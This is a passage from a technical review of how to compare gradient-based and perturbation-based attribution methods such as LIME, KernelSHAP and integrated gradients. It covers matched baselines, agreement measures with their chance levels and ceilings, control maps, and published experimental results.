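$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The term in brackets measures how much faster the score of class $c$ rises than the probability-weighted average of all class scores. If a feature raises every class score equally, the slope of the probability with respect to that feature is zero, however steep the slope of the class score.

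Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 3 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. One feature raises both scores by 2 per unit. A second feature raises the winning score by 1 per unit and lowers the losing score by 1. The gradient of the winning score is 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The gradient of the winning probability is 0 for the first and about 0.09 for the second. The ranking of the features reverses, although the network, the input and the method are the same.

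This also happens on photographs. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows an image of a tiger cat and a boxer dog in which the Grad-CAM map for the "tiger cat" score also highlighted the boxer. A map for the probability avoids this because it subtracts the maps of the other classes.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks with identical probabilities can have very different score gradients. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, because the gradient of the probability shrinks towards zero when the network is confident. The difference between two class scores, $z_c - z_b$, avoids both problems because the shared amount cancels and there is no softmax to shrink the gradient. But explaining this difference only shows why the network scores one class above another,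 such as "greyhound" above "whippet".

In a comparison, using the same target for both methods matters more than which target the analyst picks. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods often leave the choice unclear, and that its effect shrinks as the number of classes grows. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) is stricter. It requires every method to explain the same function within each of its two models, and does not compare the size of scores between the models because their outputs are on different scales.

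### Step 2: score the same features

LIME and KernelSHAP give one score per superpixel, while most gradient-type methods give one per pixel. Because of this mismatch, a study can end up with no comparison between the two families. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on tabular, text and image data, but on images they compared LIME only with KernelSHAP, using superpixels, and gradient methods only with one another, using pixels.

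The remedy is to segment the image once, give that segmentation to LIME, and add up the pixel scores within each superpixel $J_j$, keeping their signs and including all colour channels:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \phi_u$$

The sum is the right way to pool because LIME's coefficient measures the effect of the whole patch, as the link that Garreau and Mardaoui found between LIME and integrated gradients implies. Two common shortcuts break the match:

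- **Dropping the signs before summing.** If half of a patch contributes $+0.30$ and the other half $-0.28$, removing the patch changes the target by roughly 0.02. Summing absolute values gives 0.58, and the patch moves to the top of the list.
- **Averaging instead of summing.** A patch of 1,000 pixels at 0.0005 each contributes 0.5 in total, and a patch of 50 pixels at 0.002 each contributes 0.1. The average puts the smaller patch first. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) pools by the mean, which suits a question about how intense the scores are in a region, but it doesn't match what LIME measures.

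Unequal features can also make one family look better than it is. In the *pointing game*, a method scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. In a superpixel map, all the pixels in the top patch tie for the highest score. The software package Quantus counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object, so one pixel is enough even when the patch contains hundreds or thousands. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) drew one of the tied pixels at random instead, most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP disappeared.

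Even with matched features, the segmentation affects the result. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to a classifier trained on a collection of scanned documents. Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on this collection often rely on identification codes printed on the page. With patches drawn around blocks of text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With patches from SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge the small code with the blank paper around it. A gradient map that correctly highlighted the code would have disagreed with LIME on those 10 documents because of the patches. It is therefore worth repeating a comparison with finer and coarser patches, and *Localising Shortcut Learning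 in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* recommends reporting results for several patch sizes.

### Step 3: match the quantity and the baseline

Both methods should measure the same quantity, either sensitivity or contribution. An analyst who has only a plain gradient to compare with LIME can multiply each derivative by $x_i - x'_i$ to get a rough estimate of contribution relative to the baseline $x'$. The multiplication has to come before any step that prepares the map for display, because taking absolute values or clipping negative scores removes the signs that the comparison needs.

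A fair comparison should use the same image $x'$ to fill the regions LIME hides and as the baseline for integrated gradients, which usually means changing a default setting. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline changed the sign of most features' attributions, for the same model and input. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, also treats the baseline as a source of disagreement within a single method.

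Using the same baseline for both methods makes the comparison fair, but both can still miss the same feature. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight ways of filling the patches that LIME removes from a photograph of the class "band-aid", including black, the patch's mean colour, the image's mean colour and the colours of neighbouring patches. LIME did not rank the patch with the band-aid first with any of the eight, but it did when a generative network painted a plausible background over the missing patches. They explain that LIME struggles when the filling resembles the original patch, or when the outline of the filled patch reveals what was there.

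Painted backgrounds are hard to use for both methods. The painted content depends on which other patches are missing, so integrated gradients has no single image $x'$ to start from. A more practical safeguard is to repeat the whole comparison with a second baseline, such as a blurred copy of the photograph, using it for both methods.

### Step 4: run sampling methods until repeated runs agree

LIME and KernelSHAP use random masks, so their scores vary from run to run. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. A simple way to choose the number of samples is to run the method twice with the same segmentation but different random seeds, and keep doubling the number until agreement between the two runs passes a threshold chosen in advance.

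Theory is little help in choosing the number of samples. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients approach a fixed limit, but the number of samples their proof requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. For 60 superpixels, this factor alone is about 2.8 trillion. In practice, the coefficients stabilize with far fewer samples, and the only way to find out how many are enough is to repeat the runs.

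Telnoff and colleagues measured how consistently LIME ranked patches of their documents, using the rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means an identical ranking. The correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, 0.79 with SLIC, and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid. Segmentations with more patches needed more samples to give stable rankings. An analyst who ran LIME once with Quickshift on such a document and found a poor match with integrated gradients could not tell whether the gradient map was wrong, because repeated LIME runs also matched each other poorly.

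Scores can agree closely between runs and still describe the network poorly. With the four-by-four grid, LIME's linear fit accounted for only about half of the variation in the classifier's output.

### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists to find out what practitioners count as a disagreement. Most looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs, and 24 of the 25 said that numerical values from different methods are not directly comparable. The team therefore defined six measures that use only ranks and signs. $T_a$ and $T_b$ denote the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores under methods $a$ and $b$.

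- **Feature agreement** is the share of top features in common, $|T_a \cap T_b| / k$. It ignores order, sign and everything outside the top $k$.
- **Rank agreement** is the share of the $k$ positions that hold the same feature in both lists. It ignores near misses. If one method orders four features A, B, C, D and the other D, A, B, C, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.
- **Sign agreement** is the share of top features that appear in both lists with the same sign. It ignores order.
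- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same feature, in the same position, with the same sign. It is the strictest measure and gives no partial credit.
- **Rank correlation** is Spearman's coefficient. If $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and no scores tie, it equals $1 - 6\sum_i D_i^2 / \big(d(d^2-1)\big)$. It counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. On a photograph with 60 patches, most of them irrelevant, random order among the irrelevant ones can hide a good match among the few that matter.
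- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order. It has the same weakness as rank correlation.

Garreau and Mardaoui instead used the **Jaccard index**, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, $|T_a \cap T_b| / |T_a \cup T_b|$. When both lists have length $k$, a feature agreement of $F$ always gives a Jaccard index of $F/(2-F)$, so reporting both adds no evidence. Their lists contained the features with the largest positive scores, as LIME's software displays them, rather than those with the largest absolute values.

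These measures all ignore where the patches are, so two methods that pick neighbouring patches of the same dog's ear are rated no more similar than two that pick opposite corners of the picture. The measures also ignore the size of the scores. The data scientists had good reason to distrust raw values from unmatched methods, but when the target, features, quantity and baseline are the same, integrated gradients and LIME give scores in the same units, and a large difference in size is worth reporting too.

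### An example with five superpixels

Suppose an image has five superpixels, and the two methods give these scores.

| Superpixel | Gradient-type score | LIME score | Ranks by absolute value | Ranks by signed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.18 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| D | −0.15 | −0.20 | 3 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
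| E | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 3 |

The top three superpixels by absolute value are A, B and D for the gradient-type method and A, D and C for LIME. Both lists include A and D, so feature agreement is $2/3$. Together the lists contain four different superpixels, so the Jaccard index is $2/4$. Only A has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is $1/3$.

When the patches are ranked by absolute value, the rank differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, so Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 72/120 = 0.4$. With signed values, the squares add up to 6 and the coefficient rises to 0.7, because both methods then put D, the only patch that counts against the class, in last place.

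The table below compares each result with its chance level, which is the average over every way of shuffling the LIME scores among the five patches.

| Measure | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Jaccard index, top 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
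| Spearman, absolute values | 0.40 | 0 |
| Spearman, signed values | 0.70 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, absolute values | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, signed values | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same ten scores can yield 33 per cent agreement or 80 per cent, depending on how agreement is calculated. An analyst should therefore choose the measure, the length of the list and the treatment of signs before seeing any results.

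The two methods disagree about order only in where they place superpixel B. They rank the other four patches identically, whether by absolute or signed value. An analyst couldn't learn this from any summary number, and would start with B to find out why the methods differ.

### Chance levels

A random list of three patches would reach a feature agreement of at least 0.67 about 70 per cent of the time. Any two sets of three patches out of five share at least one, and seven of the ten sets LIME could have picked share at least two with A, B and D. Spearman's coefficient is a little less prone to chance agreement. Of the 120 possible orderings, 31 reach 0.4 or more, and 14 reach 0.7 or more. With so few patches, a single image can't provide strong evidence of agreement under either measure.

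On a real photograph with $d$ superpixels, the probability that two random sets of size $k$ share exactly $m$ members is

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{d-k}{k-m}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

and a pair with $m$ members in common has a Jaccard index of $m/(2k-m)$. The expected index is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. For sets of 5 out of 60, the probabilities of sharing 0, 1, 2 and 3 patches are 0.637, 0.312, 0.048 and 0.003, with Jaccard values of 0, 0.11, 0.25 and 0.43. The expected index is about 0.05.

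For sets of 10 out of 60, the same calculation gives about 0.095. Garreau and Mardaoui report 0.05 and 0.06 for these two cases, and the figure for sets of 10 appears to be too low. Longer lists overlap more by chance, so a top-10 index must be higher than a top-5 index to show agreement beyond chance.

The formula also shows how likely a given overlap is by chance. Two top-5 lists drawn at random from 60 patches share two or more patches about 5 per cent of the time, and three or more about 0.3 per cent. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses the same calculation to test whether two sets of components inside a language model overlap more than random sets would, and *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018) measures the expected index alongside the observed one.

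Some researchers build the correction into the measure. For lists with $m$ features in common, *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) gives Kuncheva's index,

$$\frac{m d - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

which is 0 on average for random lists and 1 for identical ones. In the five-superpixel example it is $(10 - 9)/6$, or 0.17, which conveys the weakness of the evidence much better than a Jaccard index of 0.50. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports it next to the Jaccard index under the name "consistency index".

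### Ceilings

Two methods can't agree perfectly if one of them is noisy. The agreement between two runs of LIME shows how noisy it is, but it isn't quite the maximum agreement possible between LIME and integrated gradients. Both LIME runs contain sampling noise, while integrated gradients uses no random samples.

If two runs of LIME correlate at $r$ and their errors are independent, either run's expected correlation with a noise-free map is at most about $\sqrt{r}$. This limit is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for rank correlation. The figures from Telnoff and colleagues give a limit of about 0.66 for Quickshift and 0.89 for SLIC. For two noisy methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, with rerun correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$, the limit is $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$.

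Averaging several runs raises the ceiling. By the same reasoning, the average of $q$ runs correlates with another such average at $qr/(1+(q-1)r)$. Averaging ten runs would raise the rerun correlation for Quickshift from 0.43 to about 0.88, but would take ten times as much computation.

A few runs are probably enough to estimate how stable a method is. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its own stability score for LIME and SHAP barely changed with the number of runs, except for a mild distortion on one dataset when only five runs were used.

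### Control maps

Random sets of patches are a weak baseline. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and detailed areas tend to get larger scores than blank sky. Two maps that share these tendencies can easily agree more than chance would predict, even if neither depends on what the network computes. Control maps show how much agreement these tendencies can produce. An analyst sums each control map over the same superpixels and scores it with the same measure. Most control maps are unsigned, so this comparison uses absolute values.

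- **An edge map** records how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and never consults the network. It matters most when the baseline is each patch's mean colour. Filling a patch then changes it only as much as its colours vary, so both methods tend to favour patches with a lot of detail.
- **A centred blob** is brightest in the middle of the picture and fades towards the edges. It stands for the guess that the subject is in the centre.
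- **The map of another image** is the output of the same method on an unrelated photograph, laid over the superpixels of this one. It captures any tendency of the method to favour certain positions.
- **Patch area** is a useful fourth control, because a sum over more pixels tends to be larger, as does the effect of removing them.

Suppose that integrated gradients and LIME have a correlation of 0.55, and that each correlates at 0.70 with the edge map. The partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for edges:

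$$r_{ab\cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}} = \frac{0.55 - 0.49}{0.51} \approx 0.12$$

A shared tendency to highlight edges would by itself produce most of the apparent agreement between the two maps. If each method correlated with the edge map at only 0.50, the result would be 0.40.

A low partial correlation does not prove that the agreement was spurious. If the network uses the dog, and the dog is in the middle of the picture, two accurate maps will both resemble the central blob. Photographs with the subject off to one side help to separate these possibilities, because the blob and the subject then cover different patches. Controls can't replace tests with randomised networks, which check more directly whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

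With hundreds of images, even agreement barely above chance will be statistically significant, so the margin over the best control is more informative than the significance level. The uncertainty of that margin should be estimated by resampling whole images, because patches within an image are not independent.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions, and fill it in for integrated gradients on an image classifier. The table shortens their example and adds what LIME would need for a fair comparison.

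| Item | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Model and target | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; score of the predicted class | Same network, class and score, not the usual probability |
| Features and display | Pixels | Superpixels, with the segmentation settings and the rule for summing pixel scores |
| Baseline | Blurred copy of the image | Same blurred copy as the filling |
| Meaning of absence | Replacement by one reference image | Same, with a fair coin for each superpixel |
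| Path or sampling | Straight line, 200 steps | Number of masked images and how LIME weights them |
| Guaranteed properties | Scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ | No such guarantee |
| Approximation error | Below 1 per cent, against 2,000 steps | Random seeds and agreement between reruns |
| Sanity check | Result with randomised weights | Same test |
| Faithfulness and stability | One score for each | Same scores, plus the fit of the linear model |
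| Known failure modes | Saturation; unnatural images along the path | Unnatural masked images; fillings that resemble the patch |

The checklist is offered as a proposal, not as an agreed standard, and was designed for attributions in general. A study that compares two methods also has to state the agreement measure, the value of $k$ and whether it ranked signed or absolute scores. It should report each agreement figure with its chance level, its ceiling, the score of the best control map, the number of images and the spread across them.

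## How much agreement experiments have found

Few experiments have compared gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations of the same predictions under matched conditions. Many more have compared methods within one family or graded each method against an outside standard, such as an expert's outline of an object, but these experiments don't measure how often the two families agree.

### LIME and integrated gradients on images

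Garreau and Mardaoui ran the most direct comparison on images, to test whether the link they had derived between LIME and integrated gradients roughly holds for trained networks. They used both methods to explain the network's output for its top-ranked class, with the same superpixels and the same baseline (each superpixel's mean colour). LIME used 1,000 masked images per explanation, and integrated gradients used 20 steps. For each image, they measured the overlap between the two methods' top superpixels with the Jaccard index.

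Four of the networks classified 32-by-32-pixel colour images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The other three were larger pretrained networks that classified 299-by-299-pixel photographs from the ImageNet competition. Each figure in the table is an average over 1,000 images. The last column estimates the number of shared patches from the top-5 index. These estimates are slightly too high because the published figures are averages of the index, not of the overlap.

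| Network | Images | Layers | Top-5 Jaccard | Top-10 Jaccard | Shared patches in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
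| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

On InceptionV3, the two methods shared about half of their top five patches, which Garreau and Mardaoui report as a Jaccard index of a third.

This is far more agreement than random lists would produce. With 60 superpixels, the reported average, the chance level for top-5 lists is 0.05, and the lowest top-5 result is seven times that. Correcting the top-10 chance level from 0.06 to about 0.095 does not change the conclusion, since the lowest top-10 result, 0.36, is still almost four times the corrected level.

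It is less clear how much of the overlap depends on what the networks learned, because the experiment had no control maps. With a mean-colour baseline, an edge map might have matched both lists fairly well.

Sampling noise could instead have lowered the figures. The reported results do not include how well two runs of LIME agreed with each other, and the experiment used Quickshift, the segmentation algorithm that gave the least stable rankings in Telnoff and colleagues' tests on scanned documents. LIME may well be more stable on photographs, but if its top five patches changed from run to run, 0.35 would understate how similar the methods are.

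Garreau and Mardaoui found that the methods' scores were quite different even though their top patches overlapped. In the examples they looked at, when the methods picked different patches, the patches were often close together. Someone comparing the two pictures would therefore probably judge them more alike than the Jaccard index suggests.

### Six methods on tabular data and text

Krishna and colleagues compared more methods, but with less control over what each one measured. They used two perturbation methods (LIME and KernelSHAP) and four gradient methods (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients). Their two tabular datasets were COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has 20 features describing loan applicants. The COMPAS models predicted whether a commercial tool had rated each defendant at high risk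 of reoffending.

The clearest pattern on tabular data was that the gradient methods split into two groups. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different groups always disagreed strongly, regardless of the measure, the length of the feature list or the model. Han and colleagues later found the same division between sensitivity and contribution.

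The methods sometimes disagreed severely on individual predictions. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning one method tended to reverse the other's ranking of features.

Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were slightly higher than the other measures on COMPAS, but both have high chance levels. The team compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. Random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a value of 0.75 or 0.80 would be little better than chance.

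On text, the experiment did measure agreement between gradient and perturbation methods. The model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, and it sorted news items into four topics with about 91 per cent accuracy. The team explained its predictions for 7,600 test sentences. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. The gradient methods correlated better with one another than with either perturbation method.

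If the two ranges cover every pair, the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP must have been about 0.4, the only value in both ranges. LIME would then have agreed with the gradient methods at least as well as with KernelSHAP, the other perturbation method. That would be another reason not to treat the perturbation methods as one group.

The stricter measures gave much lower figures on text. For the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10 per cent of the time. Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement on over 90 per cent of the top words, but the agreement expected by chance is also low. The average sentence had about 44 words, so two random rankings would put the same word in a given position only about 2 per cent of the time. Feature agreement, a looser measure, reached 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times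 input, against a chance level of 0.25.

Agreement on text seems to be low. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) found that in most cases none of the methods they chose agreed with one another. Agreement was lowest for a model based on the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and for tasks whose input is a pair of texts. They recommend ending the practice of grading explanations by their rank correlation with other methods.

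### The missing comparison on images

On images, Krishna and colleagues compared methods only within each family, using a ResNet-18 network's predictions for 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95 on image segments. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 on pixels, and the other gradient pairs also agreed poorly. The later version of the paper adds datasets and measures but still doesn't compare methods across families on images.

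Neither number is good evidence of what a cross-family comparison would have found. The segments came from PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which people have outlined whole objects, so many images probably had only a few segments. The team noticed no significant change in the scores beyond 50 masked images, which fits this. Agreement is easy with few segments. An image of one object and its background has only two features, the case where equal-weight LIME must match Shapley values.

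The figure of 0.001 compares a contribution method with a sensitivity method. It is also based on rankings of individual pixels, where noise can hide a pattern that would be visible over larger areas.

### What practitioners report

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one explanation method, and 21 said they had often found that explanations of the same prediction disagreed. One recalled that a past bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another.

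The team recruited interviewees from three American technology and finance companies through groups and mailing lists devoted to explainable machine learning. People on such lists probably compare explanations more than most, so the interviews are better evidence that disagreement is a familiar problem among specialists than of how often it occurs across the industry.

The team then showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to a different group of 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. In 68 per cent of responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. That share does not estimate how common disagreement is, because the team selected the examples. According to the main text, the examples were meant to show various levels of agreement, but according to an appendix, each was the prediction on which the two methods had their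 highest rank correlation. If the appendix is right, participants saw disagreement even where the methods agreed most by that measure.

When explanations disagreed, participants often chose between them for reasons that did not depend on the prediction being explained, such as already knowing one method or its paper being more recent. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and the most common reason was that it suits tabular data. Of the reasons they gave for choosing integrated gradients, 86 per cent were that its paper was better.

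### Studies that grade methods separately

A larger group of studies runs methods from both families but compares each one with an outside standard. Ancona and colleagues tested four gradient methods and a simple perturbation method on images and text. Their measure, Sensitivity-n, captures how closely the summed scores of $n$ features track the change in output when those features are removed together. This shows how well each method predicts the effect of removing features, not whether two methods give similar scores.

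Two methods can score the same on a test even when their maps are very different. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) gives an example, though only for gradient-type methods. A tiny network was trained to recognise a four-pixel shape anywhere in an 8-by-8-pixel image. On a *deletion* test, which removes pixels in order of importance and records how the output falls, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all scored 0.455. But the overlap between the map and the true shape was 0.54 for integrated gradients and below 0.25 for the other two. In a second experiment, with realistic images of 3D scenes, a map of random numbers had the same deletion score as the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

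Comparing maps with experts' annotations raises a similar problem. On chest X-rays, integrated gradients and occlusion both match radiologists' outlines of disease less well than a separate group of radiologists does. These scores do not show whether the two methods agree with each other, because their maps can miss an outline in the same place or in different places. A map that matches poorly may still describe the network correctly, because the network might be relying on something outside the diseased area.

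In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in a study with 166 participants. Each participant saw maps from only one method and estimated how accurately a ResNet-50 classified images of a given class. People who saw Grad-CAM maps were off by about 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. But guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

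Grad-CAM and LIME had almost identical deletion scores in that study, 0.127 and 0.128. But on monotonicity, another measure of how well a map predicts the effect of changing pixels, Grad-CAM scored 0.73 and LIME scored 0.49. This difference suggests that the two methods' explanations are not equivalent, despite their similar deletion scores. The study did not measure the overlap between the maps.

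### Vision transformers and language models

The networks in these agreement studies are small or old by current standards, and direct comparisons on newer architectures seem scarce. Recent work runs both families of methods on newer architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) evaluates 13 methods on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies gradient methods, LIME and occlusion to six language models and tests how faithful each method is to the model's behaviour. Scores of this kind can't replace a measurement of agreement, as the deletion scores above show.

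*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) examines whether a language model's written explanation draws on the same parts of the prompt as its answer. It uses LIME, a perturbation-based method, and LIG, a form of integrated gradients, to rank the same sets of written explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods put the same explanation first only about 20 per cent of the time.

This is weaker evidence that the methods disagree about the prompt than it may seem, because they ranked whole explanations, and that ranking can change even when two methods give fairly similar scores to the words of the prompt. The agreement also needs to be compared with the chance level, which depends on the number of explanations per question. Two random rankings would put the same explanation first 20 per cent of the time with five explanations, but only 5 per cent of the time with 20.

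A training experiment in the same work is more informative. When fine-tuning improved a model's consistency as measured with either LIME or LIG, most of the improvement did not appear when measured with the other. If the two methods had been nearly interchangeable on these models, most of the improvement should have appeared with both.

### How firm the trends are

The best evidence that agreement falls with depth comes from the CIFAR-10 networks. As depth increased from 4 to 12 layers, the top-5 Jaccard index fell from 0.81 to 0.71. Larger size or much higher accuracy can't explain the decline, because the number of parameters fell from about 1 million to 550,000 and accuracy rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. The choice of images can't easily explain it either, because an index between 0 and 1, averaged over 1,000 images, has a standard error of at most 0.016.

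However, the experiment used only one network at each depth, and retraining the same network from a different random start might also change the index. Garreau and Mardaoui do not report by how much. The one-layer network may match almost perfectly only because the effects of its patches are nearly additive, which guarantees agreement.

The ImageNet results are weaker evidence about depth. MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 have almost the same top-5 index despite a difference of 33 layers. InceptionV3 has a lower index, but it also has the most parameters, the highest accuracy and a different design. The index is much lower for the ImageNet networks than for the CIFAR-10 networks, but the ImageNet networks also use larger images and many more classes. The number of superpixels may differ too, which would change the index expected by chance. For example, if CIFAR-10 images had 20 superpixels instead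 of 60, random top-10 lists would have an expected index of 0.34.

Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement on neural networks than on logistic regression, although their networks were slightly less accurate on both tabular datasets. Neely and colleagues found the least agreement on their most complex model. Explanations seem likely to agree less on more complex models, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of depth.

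Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on whether the features are pixels or larger regions. They found agreement of 0.001 on pixels and 0.90 on segments, but the two figures come from different explanation methods as well as different features.

There is good statistical reason to expect more agreement when features are larger. Suppose two maps share a weak signal that is constant within each patch, and each map also has independent noise at every pixel. Summing over a patch then reduces the noise relative to the signal, just as averaging repeated LIME runs does, and the same formula applies. A correlation of 0.001 across pixels becomes 0.50 across patches of 1,000 pixels. Two maps that appear unrelated pixel by pixel could therefore agree moderately well about which regions matter. Real maps may not share such a signal, but anyone with the pixel scores could check by summing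 them over patches of increasing size.

Explanation methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven, and more still on text. Krishna and colleagues took this as a sign that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Part of the difference arises because random rankings match less often when there are more features. Two random rankings put the same feature in a given position one time in seven on COMPAS and one time in 20 on German Credit, so agreement measured by matching positions would be lower on German Credit even if the methods were equally unrelated on both datasets.

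Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is zero for any number of features. In the later version of the paper, the team used it, along with pairwise rank agreement, on neural networks trained on four tabular datasets with between 7 and 128 features. They found no drastic change overall, but on the dataset with 128 features, LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods. This suggests that a large number of features may reduce agreement between the two families in particular, but the dataset differs from the other three in much more than its number of features. Dividing the same photographs into 10, 50 and 200 superpixels would be a cleaner test, since neither the network nor the images would change.

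## Finding the cause of a disagreement

In the example with five superpixels, the gradient-type method gave superpixel B a score of 0.25 and LIME gave it 0.05. Two measurements help explain such a gap: how far the class score falls when only B is removed from the photograph, and how far it rises when only B is added to the baseline image. If the two changes are about equal, B's effect probably doesn't depend on the rest of the picture, and the most likely causes of the gap are a mismatched setting or too few samples. If they differ, B interacts with other superpixels, and the methods may disagree because they test B in different surroundings.

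### Saturation and redundancy

A feature that matters can look irrelevant if another one is enough to keep the score at its maximum, as with the two wheels in $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. The typical sign is that the plain gradient and occlusion give a patch an attribution near zero, while integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values give it a clearly positive one. Another sign is that the drops from removing patches one at a time add up to much less than the drop from removing them all.

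Removing patches in pairs confirms the diagnosis. Let $\Delta_i$ be the drop in the target when patch $i$ disappears, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the drop when $i$ and $j$ disappear together. Then compute

$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

The value is positive when the two patches can substitute for each other, negative when each depends on the other for its effect, and zero when their effects add up. It is 1 for $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ and −1 for $x_1 x_2$, so this check distinguishes two functions to which integrated gradients, Shapley values and equal-weight LIME all gave the same scores.

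A photograph with 60 superpixels has 1,770 pairs, so testing all of them takes less computation than two default runs of LIME. But testing pairs can miss redundancy among three or more features. If a picture shows three wheels and any one is enough for the classification, removing two of them changes nothing, and the analyst has to remove larger groups. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes one way to search for such a group. The algorithm blurs the photograph a little at a time, always adding the two points with the steepest gradients, until the class probability falls to chance level. If the score is completely saturated, the gradients are zero at the start and can't guide the search, so random groups are a safer first try.

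The softmax can also cause saturation when the network is very confident. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), a classifier tested on small colour images gave 59 per cent of them a probability above 0.99. If the gradient reappears when the analyst explains the class score instead of the probability, the softmax was the cause.

### Neighbourhood size

Two methods can disagree because one uses inputs close to the photograph and the other uses inputs far from it. Researchers can test for this by widening or narrowing each method's range of inputs and seeing whether the explanations converge.

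The size of the neighbourhood is set by the noise level $\sigma$ in SmoothGrad and by the kernel width $\nu$ in LIME. LIME weights each altered image by $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, where $D$ is 1 minus the square root of the share of patches still on. The default $\nu$ is 0.25. The table shows the score of either feature in $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at $(1,1)$ as $\sigma$ and $\nu$ grow.

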